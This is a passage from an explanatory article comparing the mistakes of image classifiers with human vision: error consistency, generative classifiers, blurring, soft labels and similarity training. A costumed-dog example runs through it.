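| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | About 1 million | 50.1% | 0.24 |
| Large vision transformer | About 1 million | 70.6% | 0.22 |
| Large vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.21 |
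| BiT-M (convolutional) | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.25 |
| SWSL (convolutional) | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.24 |
| Noisy Student (convolutional) | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.17 |
| CLIP | 400 million, with text | 70.8% | 0.28 |

Networks trained on larger image collections were usually more accurate, and the best were more accurate than people. Their mistakes became only slightly more human-like, or not at all. Noisy Student was the most accurate network but had a lower error consistency with people than an ordinary ResNet-50, partly because error consistency cannot be high when two observers' accuracies are far apart. Small differences in the last column mean little, since another ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 0.18 instead of 0.21.

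SimCLR learns mostly without labels, by matching altered copies of the same photograph. It did better on noisy and low-contrast images than the other networks trained without labels, which did no better than ordinary networks. Geirhos and colleagues found the same improvement in networks trained with labels on images altered in the same way, so the alterations had made the difference.

Networks given more adversarial training, which teaches them to resist small malicious changes to images, more often followed shape over texture, as people do. But they also handled random damage worse, and rotating images by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. A developer looking only at error consistency would have preferred the network with the strongest adversarial training to an ordinary ResNet-50, although it got more images wrong.

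On five of the 17 sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred photographs and cue-conflict images), people were still more accurate than the networks, and the more accurate networks also made more human-like mistakes. On the other 12, where the best networks had overtaken people, the more accurate networks did not make more human-like mistakes. Part of the reason may be that the highest error consistency a network can reach rises as its accuracy gets closer to people's. Improvement narrows that gap for a network that is behind people but widens it for one that is already ahead.

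Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts, so they compared networks with each other on sketches. ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.74 with VGG-16, a network of a different design trained on the same photographs, but only 0.44 with another ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs. On edge drawings the figures were 0.68 and 0.10, though on silhouettes they were almost equal. If they are right about shortcuts, replacing one classifier trained on undressed pets with another may not help much with the costumed dog. Training on photographs of dressed-up pets seems more promising.

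A failure on costumes would barely change the averages. If costumes were an eighteenth set and a network's error consistency on them fell from 0.3 to 0, its overall average would fall by 0.3 / 18, or about 0.017, which is less than the difference between the two ordinary ResNet-50s.

### Classifying by reconstruction

Ordinary classifiers are discriminative, meaning that they learn only to separate labels. A generative model learns what images look like. Text-to-image models such as Imagen and Stable Diffusion learn this by removing noise from pictures with the help of a written description. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, used such models as classifiers without training them to classify. For the costumed dog, the method would work like this:

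1. Add random noise to the photograph.
2. Run the model on the noisy picture twice, once with the description "A bad photo of a dog" and once with "A bad photo of a cat".
3. Compare each reconstruction with the original photograph by squaring the difference at every pixel and adding up the squares.
4. Repeat with other random noise of various strengths, and average the errors for each description, giving weaker noise more weight.
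5. Return the label whose description produced the smaller average error.

The method relies on Bayes' rule. If all labels are equally likely before anyone sees the image, the most probable label is the one that makes the image most probable. The method estimates that probability from the reconstruction error, and a smaller error indicates a more probable image. Stable Diffusion compares compressed versions of the pictures instead of pixels. Parti, a third model in the study, generates images piece by piece and can calculate the probability directly, so it doesn't need the noise.

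In an invented example, a model classifies an image of a dog in a cat costume with felt ears and a striped tail. When the model restores the image using the description "dog", the error is 5 on the muzzle and 30 on the ears and tail, which it turns into a dog's. When it uses "cat", the error is 5 on the ears and tail and 20 on the muzzle, which it distorts. The totals are 35 for "dog" and 25 for "cat", so the model answers "cat". Because the errors add up over all the pixels, a large costume can outweigh a small visible muzzle, even if the muzzle is all a person needs to recognise a dog.

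Jaini and colleagues tested the three models on the same 17 sets of images. The table's figures for people come from Wolff and colleagues.

| Observer | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one sentence per label | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
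| CLIP, 80 sentences per label | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |

All three generative models followed shape about as often as people did, but only Imagen's mistakes were more human-like than CLIP's. The two rows for CLIP show that its shape bias depended heavily on wording. With 80 sentences per label, it was 57%. With one sentence per label, as the generative models used, it was 80%, much closer to theirs.

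All three models were considerably worse than people at recognising rotated objects and also struggled to generate an upside-down dog. Imagen did badly on images that kept only fine detail.

Jaini and colleagues also tried ambiguous pictures, such as the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. The models reconstructed a duck facing left when the description was "an image of a duck" and a rabbit facing right when it was "an image of a rabbit", which matches how people see them. The models could also correctly place a face in a rock that resembles one. A model like this could presumably find the cat in a photograph of the costumed dog. But finding a cat when the description mentions one does not show whether the model can tell which animal is really there.

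A strong shape bias might even make the costume more misleading, because false ears and a tail change the dog's outline while the fur on its muzzle keeps its texture. We can't tell from the shape test whether this happens, because the test uses repainted objects and the costume changes shape and texture together.

### Blurring the picture instead

Imagen processed the test images at 64 by 64 pixels, down from the original 224 by 224. Wolff and colleagues suspected that the lost detail, rather than the generative method, made Imagen's answers more human-like. They tested this on a large version of OpenCLIP, an open model built like CLIP, without retraining it.

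| Images given to OpenCLIP | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| Shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, then enlarged | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
| Blurred | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |
| Filtered to maximise error consistency | 95% | 73% | 0.38 |

Blurring images raised OpenCLIP's score above Imagen's 0.31 and halved the remaining gap to people. In February 2026, Wolff and colleagues described this as the best result yet on the benchmark. Almost every other model they tried also improved with some blur, though too much blur made the models' mistakes less human-like again. Earlier researchers had trained networks on blurred images, with much smaller gains.

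Blurred images probably make the model answer more as people do because they give it roughly the information that participants in the human experiment had. The eye blurs what it sees, and the participants had only 200 milliseconds to look, which makes people less sensitive to fine detail.

The 0.38 score is probably somewhat too high, since the researchers fitted the filter to the same images and human answers they used to score it. They also used those images to choose the best amount of blur. But a filter based on 1979 measurements of human vision, which they had no chance to tune, scored 0.365, so fitting does not explain all of the improvement.

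The case against the generative explanation is strongest for Imagen, which received the smallest images of the three models. Stable Diffusion and Parti received images 512 and 256 pixels on a side, respectively, and still had shape biases above 90%. Shrinking the input can't explain their results in the same way, although Stable Diffusion's compression may also discard detail.

Blurring could easily make the classifier's answer worse for the costumed dog. It would hide the elastic strap and the weave of the felt but leave the outline of the pointed ears. The classifier might then answer as people do after a brief glance, whereas a shelter needs a more careful judgement.

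### Mixing the two kinds of training

Imagen and CLIP differ in design, size and data as well as in training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of generative training. In a May 2026 study, Chang Ortega and colleagues kept all three constant and changed only the balance between discriminative and generative training.

They used a network that can do both jobs with the same scores. For labels, it applies softmax as usual. It also uses the softmax denominator to measure how probable the image itself is. During training, the network learns to give the correct label a high probability. It also learns to produce a larger denominator for real images and a smaller one for images that it generates itself. The balance between the two goals is:

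training goal = (1 − α) × label goal + α × image goal

Training ranges from purely discriminative at an α of 0 to purely generative at an α of 1. The program rescales the image goal so that both goals have a comparable influence. For each kind of data, the researchers trained 11 networks across this range and compared them with people on six tests.

| What the test compares with people | Best α |
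|---|---|
| Which distorted image patches look alike | About 0.6 |
| How glossy a surface looks | 0.5 |
| How answers are divided on CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.8 |
| Which unusual images cause mistakes | About 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Whether shape or texture decides the label | About 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Which parts of an object matter for recognising it | 0.3 |

A mixture was the closest match on all six tests, but nine of the 11 networks were mixtures, so this would happen about 30% of the time if α made no difference and the tests were independent. The purely generative network is also at a disadvantage, because it never learns to assign labels and several of the tests require them. The smooth rise and fall of the results around the best mixtures is more convincing, because chance would not usually produce it.

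A previous study found that a generative model predicted people's judgements of gloss better than a discriminative one. But when the networks' design and everything else were kept equal, the purely discriminative network did better than the purely generative one, and an even mixture did better than either.

The gains were modest on the tests closest to the costume. Shape bias rose with α, but the best mixtures reached only about 70%, compared with 96% for people. Their error consistency remained below that of Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which had much more training data. (Chang Ortega and colleagues put the level between people at about 0.39, not 0.43, so the distance from human agreement depends partly on whose figure a reader uses.)

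The best balance also ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. A setting of 0.8 reproduced people's uncertainty, but a lower setting was best for making the classifier use the same parts of an object as people do. Using the right parts may matter more for disguises, since a person can identify a dog in a costume from its muzzle. Testing each setting on images of costumes would show whether it does.

### Training on people's divided answers

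In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues trained networks on soft labels. They first built the CIFAR-10H dataset by collecting people's answers for all 10,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set. These pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so people often disagree about them.

The researchers recruited 2,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. After some practice, each person labelled 200 pictures, 20 from each of the ten categories, by clicking one of ten labels arranged around the picture, whose positions varied between participants. Participants had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to be quick as well as accurate. An obvious picture appeared every 20 trials, and the researchers excluded 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. That left 511,400 answers, about 51 per picture.

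They then trained eight convolutional network designs on these pictures, once with the usual single label per picture and once with the soft labels. Each training run used only 9,000 pictures, which helps explain the fairly low accuracy in the table. The figures are averages over the eight designs. A lower cross-entropy means the network gave more probability to the correct label.

| Test pictures | Accuracy, single labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Cross-entropy, single labels | Cross-entropy, soft labels |
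|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other CIFAR-10 pictures | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Soft labels helped more on the less familiar pictures. The networks also became much less confident when they were wrong, but only slightly less confident when they were right. Peterson and colleagues report that the networks were harder to fool with adversarial examples too.

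The researchers built ImageNet-Far from ImageNet pictures of animals and objects that only loosely fit CIFAR-10's labels. They counted "deer" as the right answer for an ibex, which is a wild goat, and for a gazelle, which is an antelope. Part of the improvement may therefore consist of labelling animals by what they resemble. A network that does this would also label the costumed dog "cat".

#### Where the gain comes from

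To test whether soft labels help only by stopping a network from becoming too certain, Peterson and colleagues compared several ways of fine-tuning networks already trained on CIFAR-10. With the VGG design, the cross-entropy between the network's probabilities and people's answers on new pictures was 0.54 after fine-tuning on single labels. It fell to 0.42 with one soft label shared by every picture in a category, and to 0.34 with a separate soft label for each picture. So it helps to know which particular cats look like dogs, as well as how often people confuse cats with dogs in general.

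That 0.34 is lower than the 0.55 that Chang Ortega and colleagues report between two groups of people. A network can apparently predict one group's answers better than a second group's answers do, perhaps because it averages out individual people's mistakes.

Soft labels from a machine were less useful. Geirhos and colleagues used CLIP to relabel ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, then trained one ResNet-50 on CLIP's top choice for each photograph and another on its probabilities for all the classes. Neither was clearly more accurate on unusual images or more consistent with people than an ordinary ResNet-50. The experiment used different images and a different scale from Peterson and colleagues' experiment, so it doesn't prove that the results differed because Peterson's labels came from people.

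#### When people agree about the costume

Soft labels add little when people agree about a picture. In the earlier invented survey, 96% of people answered "dog" when asked what animal the photograph showed. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of only 1.8%. Its training penalty would be 4.02 with the single label "dog" and 3.86 with the soft label, so both would push it towards "dog" about equally hard. Including costumed dogs in the training images would help more than changing the label.

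How the question is worded matters more here than how soft the label is. If the developer had asked what the animal looks like, the soft label would have been 82% "cat", and training on it would have taught the network to classify the animal by its costume.

### Training on judgements of similarity

People can also judge which things belong together without naming them. In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least well. A model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and its odd one out is the picture left over after pairing the two with the most similar lists. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture.

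Higher accuracy does not seem to make classifiers answer more as people do. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports a correlation of only 0.099 between models' accuracy on ImageNet and their agreement with people's odd-one-out choices. A model's training objective affected this agreement, but its design apparently did not.

#### From a few thousand pictures to a million

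Cognitive scientists had collected millions of these choices in a dataset called THINGS, but for only a few thousand pictures. A large model trained directly on so few pictures memorises them and loses other skills. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for avoiding this. Google DeepMind presented the method in November 2025, when the work appeared in *Nature*.

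1. Take a large vision-language model and leave it unchanged, but train a small extra layer on top to reproduce people's choices in THINGS. The result is called the teacher.
2. Group about a million ImageNet photographs by how similar the teacher's lists of numbers are. Use the groups to form sets of three, typically with two related pictures and one less related.
3. For each set, record how probable the teacher makes each possible odd one out. These probabilities are soft labels for a new collection called AligNet.
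4. Train other models, the students, to give similar probabilities.

The teacher matched people's choices 61.7% of the time on test pictures from THINGS. Random guessing would score 33.3%, and the researchers estimated that no model could score above about 66.7%, because people disagree with each other.

#### Agreement at different levels

The researchers tested the student models by collecting new human choices for three kinds of set that differ in how closely related their pictures are. The table gives the range across models.

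| Pictures in each set | Before training | After training | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36% to 57% | 66% to 69% | 62% |
| From within one category | 46% to 63% | 59% to 63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70% to 94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The largest gains were for broad categories. Before training, for example, one model's lists for lizards were close to those for some plants and fruits with similar colours or backgrounds. Afterwards they were closer to those for other animals. The students could score higher than the rate at which people agreed with each other because the test compared them with the majority's choice.

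Training also made the student models' uncertainty more human-like. On the broad categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Two general vision-language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision models had done before training, but worse than the students. This comparison dates from 2025, and Google has released several newer models since.

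#### Unfamiliar images

The training also helped with some unfamiliar images. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave models one labelled example of each category and tested them on the remaining images. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and image collection. It also improved for every model on tests where the training and test pictures showed different varieties of the same category.

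After similarity training, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, the hard photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues had selected. One model's accuracy rose by a factor of 1.6. If both figures describe the same model, it went from about 16% to 25%, still far below the 92.6% that the largest Perception Encoder reached in 2025 with large-scale training.

This method does not address the problem raised by the costumed dog. People are asked to pick the odd one out without being told whether to judge by species or appearance. Shown a dog, a cat and a dog in a cat costume, those who judge by species will pick the cat, and those who judge by appearance will pick the dog without a costume.

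Scaling up could also repeat a mistake many times. Unlike the choices in THINGS, which people made, those in AligNet all came from the teacher, and no person checked them. If the teacher's list for a costumed dog is close to its lists for cats, every set that includes such a picture will train the students to group it with cats.

### Whether to copy people's mistakes

A classifier that was never wrong would have an error consistency of 0 with people. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible score on the 17 sets is 0.674, which a model can reach only by getting about a third of the images wrong. Past a certain point, improving this score therefore conflicts with improving accuracy.

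A classifier that makes human-like mistakes is useful to scientists who want a model of human vision. It can also help a system predict what people will do. Peterson and colleagues suggest that a driverless car could better anticipate nearby human drivers if it could predict their errors. A shop could use such a classifier to test whether a costume will fool customers.

Human-like answers are a drawback if the classifier is supposed to catch people's mistakes. Suppose a shelter worker and a classifier each label the same 1,000 photographs as dogs or cats, and each gets 900 right. A colleague then checks every photograph on which they disagree.

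| Error consistency between worker and classifier | Photographs to check | Mistakes nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 108 | 46 |

At 0.4, roughly the level between two people, the colleague has less to check, but more than four times as many mistakes get through. Chang Ortega and colleagues similarly warn that a model made more human-like may also reproduce people's errors, biases and overconfidence.

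A developer can separate the photographs that people get right from those that fool them, to see whether the classifier now agrees more with people's correct answers or with their mistakes. Suppose a test has 100 photographs of dogs in cat costumes, and most people say "dog" for 80 of them and "cat" for the other 20.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "dog", of the 80 that people recognise | 32 | 56 |
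| Labelled "dog", of the 20 that fool people | 6 | 1 |
| Labels that match the majority of people | 46 | 75 |
| Labels that match the species | 38 | 57 |

Agreement with people rose by 29 points and accuracy by 19. The classifier now mislabels as cats five dogs that it used to label correctly, and each of these errors raises the agreement score. A shelter that knows the species from its own records should train on those records for the 20 difficult photographs, and use people's answers only where it has no better labels.
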